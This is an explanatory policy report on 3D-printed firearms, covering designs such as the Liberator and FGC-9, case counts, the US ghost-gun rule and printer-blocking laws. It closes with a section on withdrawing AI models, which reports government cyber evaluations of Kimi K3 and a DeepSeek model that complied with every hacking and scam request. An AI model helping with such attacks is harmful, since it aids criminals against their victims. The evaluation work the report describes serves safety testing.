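*Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) reports that police agencies tested the Liberator and found that it worked and could hurt the shooter as well as the target. Its low-metal design caused most of the alarm in 2013. Two British journalists printed one and took the parts onto a Eurostar train, and an Israeli television crew got one into parliament. *Printing Terror*, a 2024 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that the feared hijackings did not happen.

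People could also make guns at home long before they had 3D printers. Resistance groups in the Second World War copied British submachine guns in secret workshops. In 1998 Philip Luty, a British opponent of gun control, published instructions for making a metal submachine gun, and they still circulate online. Anyone prepared to do the metalwork therefore had a better option than the Liberator, so the Liberator probably added little harm.

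Armament Research Services (ARES), a weapons consultancy, divides printed guns into three types. Schaufelbühl and colleagues used these types to sort the designs they found on seven websites between early 2021 and April 2023.

| Type | What the maker needs besides a printer and ammunition | Reliability | Distinct designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully printed, such as the Liberator | Almost nothing | Lowest | About 85 |
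| Hybrid, such as the FGC-9 | Metal parts that the law does not treat as gun parts | Higher | About 170 |
| Parts-kit gun | Factory-made gun parts, which many countries restrict | Highest | More than 750 |

Parts-kit guns are popular in the United States, where federal law generally treats only the frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism) as the firearm. An American can print that part and buy the rest with little scrutiny. Most European countries also restrict the other parts, so a hybrid is more useful there.

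The survey recorded 2,133 entries, but many were duplicates or the same gun with different decoration. At least eight years after the takedown, the Liberator and its variants made up more than 70 of the entries, posted by more than ten accounts.

### The FGC-9 and its designer

According to The Conversation's *Who designed the FGC-9?*, earlier printed guns needed regulated parts, were unreliable or could not fire common ammunition. The FGC-9 was based on one of these guns, but its designers replaced several factory-made parts with ones that a user could print or make from ordinary materials. They also improved the gun's accuracy and wrote a detailed guide for beginners, in metric units for readers outside the United States.

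ARES judged the FGC-9 broadly comparable to a commercial 9mm pistol or carbine in firepower, and potentially in durability. This assessment may not be independent, because the ARES report lists "Ivan T." as an author, and he is probably the designer known as Ivan the Troll, who helped develop the gun. But its later use by insurgents and criminals suggests that at least some copies work well enough to be useful.

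The FGC-9's chief designer called himself JStark1809. *Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023), a report for the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) at King's College London, identifies him as Jacob Duygu, a German born to Kurdish refugees. Duygu had trained with an assault rifle in the German army and wanted a gun at home. He could have applied for a license, but he thought gun ownership was a human right and objected to asking permission. In 2018 he considered smuggling in rifle parts, then decided the risk of prison was too great. A gun with no regulated parts solved his problem, and he came to see it as a solution for everyone else living under strict gun laws.

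In interviews, Duygu talked about resisting tyranny and said his group disliked racists. But Basra attributes more than 700 anonymous comments on the message board 4chan to him, many of them racist or antisemitic and some threatening to kill politicians. Basra bases the attribution on repeated images, personal details and unusual punctuation habits, and one comment gave Duygu's Twitter handle. Basra found no sign that Duygu tried to carry out the threats. Duygu died in the summer of 2021, days after German police raided his flat.

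Duygu knew he could not control who used the design, and said he did not care if a criminal built one, because somebody else might use it to free his hometown. One of his co-designers made a similar case in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, objecting that attention went to a few guns recovered in Europe and not to the FGC-9's use as "a tool of liberation".

### A network without a headquarters

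Defense Distributed's successors were harder to find. In September 2018 Duygu complained to Cody Wilson on Twitter that a rifle design on DEFCAD, Defense Distributed's file-sharing site, was useless, and Wilson told him to fix it. They discussed working together, but that month prosecutors charged Wilson with sexual assault of a minor. DEFCAD was also having long outages after the Seattle court order that July. Duygu left messages under gun files on DEFCAD and wrote to other enthusiasts on Twitter, and those who joined him formed Deterrence Dispensed.

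Its members did not tell one another their real names or locations, and no developer depended on any other. They shared unfinished designs so others could test them and report faults, as programmers do with open-source software. An improved FGC-9 followed in April 2021, 13 months after the first. A released file can gain value through the people it attracts, as the Liberator did when some of them went on to design better guns, though the Liberator itself stayed fragile.

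The group's online community grew from almost 1,000 users in August 2019 to more than 18,000 by October 2023. A sympathetic documentary about Duygu, released in November 2020, has had more than three million views. Many of the community's users never design or make a gun, so these totals measure interest better than production.

Bans pushed the community from one platform to another but didn't break it up. When YouTube and Reddit tightened their rules, enthusiasts found smaller services that would host their files and conversations. Deterrence Dispensed began on Discord, moved to Keybase and later moved again. Schaufelbühl and colleagues often saw files disappear from one site and turn up on another. They also found no standard way of sharing files, which made them hard to track. The scattered files may also have frustrated beginners, but nobody seems to have measured how many gave up.

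Copyright law did get some files removed. Everytown, the gun-control group, sued over designs that used its name and logo, and the defendants settled, agreeing to remove them from DEFCAD and the Gatalog, a site associated with Deterrence Dispensed. Basra (2024), in *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls*, reports that one designer seems to have given his lawyer a stranger's address. The settlement covered only the designs that infringed Everytown's rights, so it could not have required the FGC-9's removal.

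The two sites are also rivals. DEFCAD charges at least $60 a year, while the Gatalog is free. The Gatalog's supporters accuse Wilson of profiting from other people's designs, and in September 2024 one of its leading figures sued him for copyright infringement.

### Insurgents, criminals and extremists

In Myanmar, rebels fighting the military junta have used FGC-9s in hit-and-run ambushes to capture factory-made guns. Chechen fighters used homemade submachine guns in the same way. A mediocre gun can be valuable to someone who needs it only long enough to get a better one. The Myanmar case is the best support for Duygu's claims about resisting tyranny, although there is no reliable count of the FGC-9s the rebels made or estimate of their effect on the fighting.

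Criminals in Europe have sold FGC-9s, with advertised prices of €900 to €2,500. But printed guns are often only part of a criminal's stock, and the men in the following two cases would still have had other guns without them. The National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* describes a 23-year-old from Bristol who received 13 years and eight months in November 2026. He had made a printed submachine gun and mailed it, but he had also bought 35 blank-firing guns and converted firearms to sell to other criminals. On December 4, 2026, Heylin (2026) reported in *Brothers caught transporting 3D-printed pistol and other weapons in Cork town* the jailing of two Irish brothers whose car contained a loaded printed pistol, a double-barreled shotgun and a replica assault rifle.

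The October 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, is often misleadingly cited as the first terrorist killing with a printed gun. Euronews (2026), for example, reported that the attacker killed two people with one. He brought six guns, five of them homemade, mostly from steel, aluminum and wood. Basra (2022) found in *The Future is Now* that the only printed part of the main gun was a small cosmetic cover. Another submachine gun in the collection had several printed parts, including its grip and magazines.

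The attacker killed two people with homemade guns that predated the FGC-9 and malfunctioned repeatedly. A locked door kept him out of the synagogue he had targeted, and his explosives were ineffective. He had written that he wanted to prove improvised guns were viable, but other far-right extremists considered the attack a failure.

Printing mattered more in the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in New York in December 2024. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) describes the weapon as a homemade gun with a printed frame and silencer. That makes it closer to the parts-kit guns popular in the United States than to the FGC-9. The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, reported in January 2025 that the suspect had allegedly used a printed gun, but that such guns turn up at crime scenes far less often than guns made from commercial kits.

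Small printed parts for ordinary guns can also be dangerous. In 2020 police arrested a West Virginia man who had sold more than 600 printed devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire automatically. One customer was an anti-government extremist who killed two people that year, but court documents and press reports don't show whether he used the device. *Printing Terror* therefore leaves the killings out of its count, which may understate the harm caused by printed parts.

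### How many cases there are

No government or international body keeps a full record of printed-gun cases, so researchers search news reports and police announcements. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of Lausanne and the Small Arms Survey, draws on searches mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, with about 5 percent of its cases coming from experts. *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) uses a similar worldwide database. A trade website's *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* counts arrests instead. *Printing Terror* covers only the far right, while *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives a total for extremists of all kinds.

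| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lausanne and Small Arms Survey | Cases worldwide | 2014–August 2023 | 186 |
| Trade website | Arrests worldwide | 2013–mid-2024 | 342 |
| Dass | Cases worldwide | 2013–August 2025 | 325 |
| *Printing Terror* | Far-right cases | January 2017–June 2024 | 35 |
| UNIDIR | Extremist incidents | January 2017–August 2025 | At least 52 |

These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. One case can also produce several arrests. The latest totals stop in August 2025, so the British and Irish sentences show that cases continued into 2026 but not whether they became more common.

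All the counts depend on what police publish and journalists notice. The Lausanne study found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020 and a sharp rise from 2021, but police were also announcing more of their seizures by then. Britain has the most far-right cases in *Printing Terror*, nine of the 35, partly because its prosecutors can use terrorism law against people who merely possess the files.

Most printed-gun cases do not involve a shooting. Of the 186 cases in the Lausanne study, 164 were seizures and only eight involved a discharge, including accidents. At least one of the eight involved an FGC-9. Dass found 80 cases involving people under 25. Shots were fired in eight of them, mostly by accident or without planning. Shootings may be undercounted, since police who recover a bullet but no gun may never learn that the gun was printed. But UNIDIR still considers printed weapons peripheral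 to the illicit arms trade.

Extremists have shown more interest in printed guns than success in making them. *Printing Terror* links 19 of its 35 cases to a violent plot, but 12 involved only files. At least six of the people who tried to make or buy a printed gun already had conventional ones. Basra noted in 2022 that printing was no shortcut, because a maker still had to get ammunition and some parts elsewhere, assemble the gun and test it without attracting attention. He knew of no jihadist cases in Europe at the time. In January 2026, *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026) described growing jihadist interest.

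### Did the 2013 order cause the growth?

One explanation for the spread of printed guns is that the State Department's order gave enthusiasts a cause and a government to defy. The other is that printers became cheap and hobbyists would have designed better guns whatever the department did.

The clearest example of attempted suppression directly provoking a new file came later. In 2019 Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey lobbied to have Ivan the Troll banned from Twitter. Twitter eventually banned him, but he came back under another name and published a printable ammunition magazine named after the senator, which he said would last "as long as the internet does". Ivan was already designing gun parts, though, and might well have released a similar magazine with a different name.

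The FGC-9 fits the provocation story badly. Duygu objected to German gun law. He had known about the Liberator since 2013 but started designing only in 2018, when he found that an existing file was no good.

The timing also does not fit a reaction to the order. Publication of designs fell in 2017 and 2018, accelerated in 2019 and rose enormously in 2021 and 2022, but defiance of the order should have caused a surge much sooner. However, Schaufelbühl and colleagues recorded when a file appeared on the sites they searched, which was often later than its original release. They could also have missed an earlier surge on sites that closed before 2021.

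Cheaper printers explain the delay better. Some important patents expired, and by 2025 a usable printer cost about $200 to $250, compared with the $8,000 reported in 2013 and the £1,700 that the British journalists paid for theirs that year. Plastics also got stronger. But a gun like the FGC-9 also required people willing to spend more than a year designing it and testing one another's work.

The second explanation therefore explains most of the growth better. Legal pressure probably had more effect on how the designers organized than on that growth. The 2018 court order and Wilson's arrest left DEFCAD's users looking for an alternative just as Duygu was recruiting. They might have built an anonymous network anyway, since many lived in countries where making a gun was a crime.

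The State Department sent its letter only three days after Defense Distributed released the Liberator, so even better data from 2013 would not show whether any increase in new designs that month was a response to the gun, the letter or the news coverage of both. The Seattle order of July 2018 would make a better test. Researchers could use archived copies of the sites, including deleted ones, to count new designers and new files each week before and after the order. They could then compare gun files with other printable designs that needed similar equipment and that no government had tried to ban. If both grew at the same rate, cheap printing would be enough to explain the increase. A jump in gun files alone, soon after the order, would suggest that the order had provoked people, especially if new designers mentioned it when they joined.

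## Controlling gun kits, parts and printers

People can copy a gun file for free, but somebody has to manufacture and ship every gun kit, so the US government could restrict kits by regulating the companies that make and ship them. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) began treating many kits as firearms. The biggest kit maker closed, and police in many cities recovered fewer ghost guns (privately made firearms without serial numbers). The rule probably caused part of this decline, although crime was also falling and states were passing their own laws. Some people now print what they might once have bought as a kit, and several states are trying to control printing too.

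### The part that legally counts as the gun

American federal law applies most of its controls to the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism, called the frame on a pistol and usually the receiver on a rifle. Licensed manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains. Anyone who buys a finished frame from a dealer goes through a background check, just as they would for a whole gun.

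Kit makers sold almost finished gun frames, which they called "80 percent" frames, along with the other parts and sometimes the tools. The nickname has no legal meaning. Because the frame still needed some work, the kit did not count as a firearm, and the seller did not need a license, a serial number, a sales record or a background check on the buyer. The Trace reports that many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble and required no more skill than assembling store-bought furniture.

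For people who could not pass a background check, a kit was a close substitute for a gun from a shop, and building one was much easier than printing a gun. But a kit company needs a factory, a website and a way of taking payment, so regulators can find it.

### What the 2022 rule changed

ATF's rule took effect on August 24, 2022. It expanded the definition of a firearm to include kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and the definition of a frame or receiver to include unfinished ones that a buyer can readily complete. Companies selling these products had to get a license, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. People who could legally own a gun could still buy a kit and build it at home.

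The rule did much less about printing. Federal law still lets people print guns for their own use, generally without serial numbers, as long as metal detectors can detect them, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026).

Much depends on the word "readily", which ATF interprets using eight factors, including the time, cost, equipment and expertise needed to finish the part. A frame that takes 20 minutes to finish clearly qualifies and a plain block of metal clearly does not, but a seller whose product falls in between may not know whether it needs a license.

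Gun owners and sellers challenged the rule in Texas. Judge Reed O'Connor held that ATF had gone beyond the Gun Control Act of 1968, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court kept the rule in force while it considered the case, then upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, noted that the Act covers weapons that a person can readily convert to fire a shot, as well as finished ones. He added that people often name an unfinished object after what it will become, as when they call an unassembled IKEA table a table.

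The challengers had argued that the definitions were invalid in every case, so the government only had to show that the Act covered some kits and some unfinished frames. The decision allowed for later challenges from companies whose products take more work to finish. The Court also did not consider whether the rule violated the Constitution.

O'Connor ruled on that question on August 17, 2026, in a case brought by the Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed, which sells kits and publishes gun files. He found that the definitions were too vague and that they violated the right to bear arms. The government had compared its rule to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws aimed to prevent accidental explosions, whereas ATF wanted to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them.

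The ruling stops ATF from enforcing the two definitions against Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members. It did not strike down the rule nationwide, as Josh C points out in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. The exception may become large, since people can still join the foundation. The government was still deciding whether to appeal in late August, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026).

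The government may also rewrite the rule. Ammoland News' *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reported in April that the Justice Department had planned a new version, dropped the plan and revived it within days. Unnamed sources told the gun-rights outlet that plastic frames would stay regulated but that companies could sell some metal ones without serial numbers. If they are right, the new rule would keep most of the old one, because plastic pistol kits were the main problem.

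### The end of Polymer80

Polymer80, a Nevada company, made more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered between 2017 and 2021, according to federal figures in The Trace. This concentration gave regulators an unusually convenient target.

Cities had started suing Polymer80 before the ATF rule took effect. Los Angeles sued in 2021 and two years later won a $5 million settlement that barred the company from selling kits to Californians without serial numbers and background checks. A court in Washington, D.C., ordered Polymer80 to pay $4 million in 2022, and Baltimore settled with it for $1.2 million in early 2024. The Trace reported that year that the company had effectively closed, and cited both the lawsuits and the rule. Their effects are hard to separate, because the rule shrank Polymer80's market while the lawsuits were costing it money.

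David Pucino of Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, told The Trace that hobbyists could not have been the main customers, because sales would then have held up. The fall in sales suggests that many buyers wanted to avoid a background check or a serial number, but it does not show that most were criminals. Some law-abiding gun owners also dislike registration, and the lawsuits had made the kits harder to buy.

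Closing Polymer80 did not remove the guns it had already sold. In 2022 and 2023 police traced 21,122 of its 9mm pistols, about 2 percent of all traced crime guns, according to Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches, and Silencers*. Recoveries of its guns reportedly fell by 43 percent from 2022 to 2024. That would be a quick decline for a durable product, but the figure covers only one brand, and some buyers may have switched to another maker's parts.

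### What the national count includes

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the most complete national count. Police reported 1,629 suspected ghost guns to the agency in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, almost 17 times as many. Based on these figures, the rule appears to have stopped the growth without reducing the total.

However, ATF also counts conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. The law treats these as machine guns even when not attached to a gun. The last column below shows the total without them.

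| Year | Ghost guns reported to ATF | Conversion devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | Not given | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | Not given | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Excluding the conversion devices, the count fell by about 11 percent in the first full year of the rule. The exact figure is uncertain because ATF's breakdown by gun type classes fewer items as machine guns than its separate count of the devices implies. One large seizure can also distort the numbers. North Dakota, which has fewer than 800,000 people, accounts for 980 of the devices, more than three times as many as California.

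Some of the earlier growth came from better reporting. Tracing normally means following a serial number from the manufacturer to the first buyer, which is usually impossible for a ghost gun. Police therefore had little reason to submit ghost guns for tracing until ATF asked them to. ATF also trained officers to recognize homemade guns, and it says that better awareness and a real increase probably both contributed to the rise. Police were tracing more guns of every kind, but total requests rose by only 54 percent between 2017 and 2022, which explains very little of the 17-fold increase in ghost gun traces. Better recognition of ghost guns might explain more, though nobody has measured how much.

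Local figures generally show a fall in ghost gun recoveries after 2022. The Trace asked a dozen police departments for their numbers, and 20 cities gave some of theirs to the Supreme Court in support of the rule. The ten cities in The Trace's article with counts for both years recovered a total of 2,885 ghost guns in 2022 and 2,363 in 2023, a fall of 18 percent. Los Angeles, which gave only a percentage, reported a 28 percent fall. These cities are not a random sample, because several departments did not track ghost guns and the cities in the court case were trying to show that the rule worked.

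### Other explanations for the decline

California is the best place to look for an effect of these controls, since it accounted for more than half of the ghost guns reported to ATF from 2017 to 2021. According to The Trace, state records show that ghost gun recoveries fell more than 23 percent by 2023, from nearly 11,000 in 2021.

Falling crime cannot explain most of that first decline. If police had been investigating fewer shootings, they should have recovered fewer ordinary guns too, but recoveries of guns with serial numbers had stayed fairly stable since 2019. That stability also suggests that few criminals replaced their kits with ordinary guns, at least in California.

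Later figures are less favorable to the rule. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports figures from the governor's office that show a 37 percent drop in ghost guns since 2021, including a 17 percent fall in 2025. If these figures count the same things as the earlier ones, then for every 100 ghost guns in 2021 there were about 77 in 2023, 76 in 2024 and 63 in 2025. The decline nearly stopped in 2024. It resumed in 2025, but gun homicides fell by 19 percent that year, so falling crime could account for all of the 2025 decline.

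State laws are harder to rule out as a cause of the decline. California banned sales of unfinished frames without serial numbers on June 30, 2022, eight weeks before the ATF rule took effect, so annual totals cannot separate the effects of the two. By 2024, at least 17 states and Washington, D.C., regulated ghost guns. Pennsylvania had no statewide ban on kits, yet ghost gun recoveries fell from 575 to 526 in Philadelphia and from 54 to 21 in Pittsburgh between 2022 and 2023. This suggests that the decline did not depend entirely on state bans, though crime was also falling there and Philadelphia had its own ordinance.

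A better study would compare neighboring states month by month, using only guns that police could identify as kit-built. It would also have to allow for the time a gun takes to get from its first buyer to a crime scene. The rule affects new sales, so if it works, recoveries should fall gradually, and an immediate drop would be suspicious.

A drop in recovered ghost guns also does not mean an equal drop in violence. ATF linked the 92,702 ghost guns reported between 2017 and 2023 to about 1,692 homicide-related offenses and 4,106 other violent crimes, or about one crime for every 16 guns. Police recovered many of the rest in other investigations. Someone who could not get a kit might have committed the same crime with an ordinary gun.

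### From kits to printers

In New York, only four of the nearly 600 ghost guns that police recovered in 2022 were 3D-printed. By 2024, printed guns made up nearly a quarter of the ghost guns recovered. These percentages do not show that criminals had switched from kits to printers or that the kit rule had achieved nothing.

The number of printed guns that police recovered rose a lot, so their share of ghost guns did not grow only because other ghost guns became rarer. If police had recovered four printed guns again in 2024, those four would have made up a quarter of the total only if the total was 16. The Trace reported late that year that the New York City police alone had recovered 382 ghost guns from crimes.

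The 2024 total determines how far this offset the decline in other ghost guns. The table shows four possibilities, with "nearly 600" rounded to 600 and "nearly a quarter" rounded to 25 percent.

| Assumed total in 2024 | Printed | Other ghost guns | Share of the decline in other ghost guns offset by printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 225 | 19% |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 32% |
| 500 | 125 | 375 | 55% |
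| 600 | 150 | 450 | 100% |

If the total stayed at 600, printed guns replaced every kit gun that disappeared, and if it fell to 400, they replaced about a third. The city's counts fell from 436 in 2022 to 400 in 2023, so complete replacement seems unlikely. However, those counts cover only guns recovered from crimes, so they cannot be used directly in the table.

Even the offset does not measure displacement. Printers were getting cheaper and gun designs better, so some people would have printed guns whether or not they could buy a kit. Police were also learning to recognize printed frames, some of which they might previously have recorded as kit guns or as unknown. In August 2024 ATF made printed guns easier to report in its tracing system, which will make comparisons with earlier years even harder.

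California's totals are a better measure of the net effect because they include both kit guns and printed guns. Printing may have replaced some of the missing kit guns, but the combined total was still 37 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021. If police recognize most of the printed guns they find, any shift to printing has offset only part of the decline in kit guns.

Printing is also a less convenient substitute for a kit, because the builder has to get a printer working, find a usable design and usually still buy metal parts. This inconvenience may not last, since a dealer who learns to print frames can sell them to people who don't print their own. ATF describes a Wisconsin man with a previous felony conviction who made guns with several printers in his basement and traded some of the guns for methamphetamine.

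### Printers that refuse to print

Rules about selling the part that the law treats as the gun have little effect once people print that part, so several states have turned to regulating the machines that make it. New York passed a law in May 2026 requiring blocking software in 3D printers. Washington State's HB 2320 instead restricts using printers and milling machines to make guns and sharing files for that purpose.

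California followed New York with AB 2047, the California Firearm Printing Prevention Act. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) lists it among ten bills that Gavin Newsom signed on September 26. The legislature had amended it heavily, and Kerry Stevenson (2026) says in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* that the final version avoided the technical problems by starting a waiting period that runs until July 1, 2027. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that the main requirement also depends on a standard from ASTM, a technical standards organization, and that printers people already own are exempt. As of December 2026, the law does not yet require any printer in California to block the printing of a gun.

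A 3D printer does not normally identify the object it is making. The user starts with a three-dimensional model, and a program called a slicer cuts it into thin layers and turns them into instructions for moving the printer's nozzle. Blocking software could check the model before slicing or the instructions afterward, either on the user's machine or on a company's server.

The simplest check compares a file with a list of known gun designs. If it looks for an exact match, even a trivial change to the file will defeat it. A more flexible system compares shapes, so it can recognize a design after someone has resized or decorated it. A third system learns from many examples what gun parts look like and estimates whether a new object is one. This might catch designs that are not on any list, but it will also wrongly flag more harmless objects.

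Many gun parts look like parts of other things. Stevenson, who writes for a 3D-printing trade site, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that this makes reliable detection impossible, citing the hand drill, which resembles a pistol. "Impossible" is probably too strong for well-known designs printed without changes, but it is fair for the hardest cases, since a spring housing or a short tube can have exactly the same shape whether it is for a gun or a garden sprayer.

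False alarms would be a problem even for good detection software, because so few prints are gun parts. Suppose one print in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95 percent of gun parts but wrongly blocks one harmless print in 1,000. For every 100,000 prints, it would block about 100 harmless objects and, usually, one gun part. Making the software more lenient would reduce the false alarms but let more gun parts through.

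The digital-rights group EFF objects that blocking software will inconvenience ordinary users, while people who want to make guns will get around it. Many printers run open-source software that owners can modify, and a blocking requirement is hard to enforce without restricting such changes. EFF also worries that printer companies would use the requirement to lock customers into their own software, that checking files on a server would reveal what people are making, and that governments or copyright owners would later ask for other objects to be blocked.

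Supporters reply that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, says in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that it "stops these weapons at the source". Others point to photocopiers designed not to copy banknotes. Counterfeiters can still use other equipment, but someone acting on impulse can no longer do much with an ordinary office copier.

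Blocking printers from making guns is harder than the banknote comparison suggests. Central banks control every genuine note design and print special patterns on the notes that copiers can recognize. Gun files carry no such mark, and their designers would remove any that somebody added. The supporters' stronger argument is that added difficulty can stop casual users.

How many it would stop is unclear. Millions of older printers will keep working, buyers can look for machines in other states, and one skilled programmer can publish modified software for others to install, as happened with DeCSS. The kit rule had an advantage because customers could not download a new Polymer80 kit after the company stopped making them.

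Before requiring the software, a state could test it on gun designs its developers had never seen and on a large collection of ordinary parts, then publish both error rates. It could also pay independent testers to try to bypass it. If a tester could do so in a few minutes and share the method, the software would probably prevent very little after its first year.

### Barrels and ammunition

A printer still cannot make a durable barrel out of plastic, and barrels are easier to define than suspicious shapes in a file. European Union law treats barrels, slides and bolts as essential components and generally restricts them as it does complete guns, so the FGC-9's designers avoided factory-made versions of these parts.

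California is moving toward European-style controls on barrels. From July 2027, buyers will have to get a barrel in person from a licensed dealer and pass an eligibility check. The rule should affect both printed guns and kits, whatever software the maker uses. But buyers in most other states can still order barrels without a background check, and a barrel is small enough to mail or carry across a state line.

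Ammunition is a broader chokepoint, because the Liberator, kit pistols, factory-made guns and even guns whose regulated parts are all homemade need it. EU countries generally sell ammunition only to people who may own the corresponding gun. US federal law prohibits some people from having ammunition but does not require background checks on buyers. California introduced its own checks in 2019, and gun owners have challenged them in court.

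Ammunition controls also burden every legal gun owner, including people who have never considered making a gun. They work best where few people own guns and most sellers are licensed. In a country where many people already keep ammunition, someone who fails a check may be able to get cartridges from a friend.

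## AI models restricted or withdrawn after release

Developers and governments have tried to withdraw AI models or restrict who uses them. When open weights were removed from major websites, copies remained elsewhere, and nobody has measured how many people the removals deterred. In 2026, American officials considered banning Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded. A ban could have restricted American companies but not foreign criminals. Hosted models were far easier to withdraw. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a US order about foreign users by cutting off all users, including Americans, the same day.

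### Two early removals

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them over a peer-to-peer network. Meta sent takedown notices to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. After one notice, GitHub removed a tool that downloaded the weights automatically, but the weights were not stored on GitHub, and people kept sharing them. That July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so most people no longer had a reason to look for the leaked one.

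In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a collection of web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 included links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page without public explanation. The abuse material is a likely but unconfirmed reason. Another Hugging Face account soon offered a copy under almost the same name, and other sites still had modified versions. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until somebody changed the address.

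Changing an address takes only a few minutes. Evidence that removal from a major host deters casual users comes from other fields, such as the British piracy study, where blocking one site did much less than blocking 53. The Stable Diffusion removal was weaker than blocking one site, because a copy remained on the same host. A better test would compare downloads of every known copy before and after a removal, but nobody seems to have published one.

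### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Outsiders therefore had 11 days to test the model while Moonshot could still change it or keep the weights private.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported their results on July 23. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The American average on the first test in the table comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

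| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exploit-writing test uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It measures progress through several stages, from crashing the software to taking control of it, so K3 could score 32.2 percent without completing an exploit.

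K3 scored far below its American rivals, but the gap overstates how much less useful it is to an attacker. The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from the public version of a stronger American model.

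The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. If K3 has a 10 percent chance each time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 22 times has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, though. The attacker also started with a foothold inside the simulated network, and nobody was defending it. On a real network, failed attempts might alert someone.

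Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that developers anywhere, including in the United States, could then use, copy, modify and distribute the model. The joint assessment gave defenders four days' notice of what K3 could do, but neither institute had any authority over Moonshot. If the results had been bad, the institutes could have issued a warning or requested a delay, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have acted on either.

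Moonshot's hosting also limited the institutes to a selection of tests. UK AISI planned to run more once it had the weights, but by then its findings could no longer affect the release.

### The argument over a ban

Besides hacking, Washington complained about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American companies accused Chinese developers of doing this. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some administration officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, describes talk of making companies liable for hosting the models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table".

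Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia had an obvious interest because it sells chips to people who run models themselves. The letter was dated July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention China.

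Many opponents of a ban still considered the models dangerous. The Just Security article points to a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It argues for more testing and for action against the Chinese developers themselves. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says open models should meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. These requirements would help before a release, but afterward a developer could add protections only to its next version.

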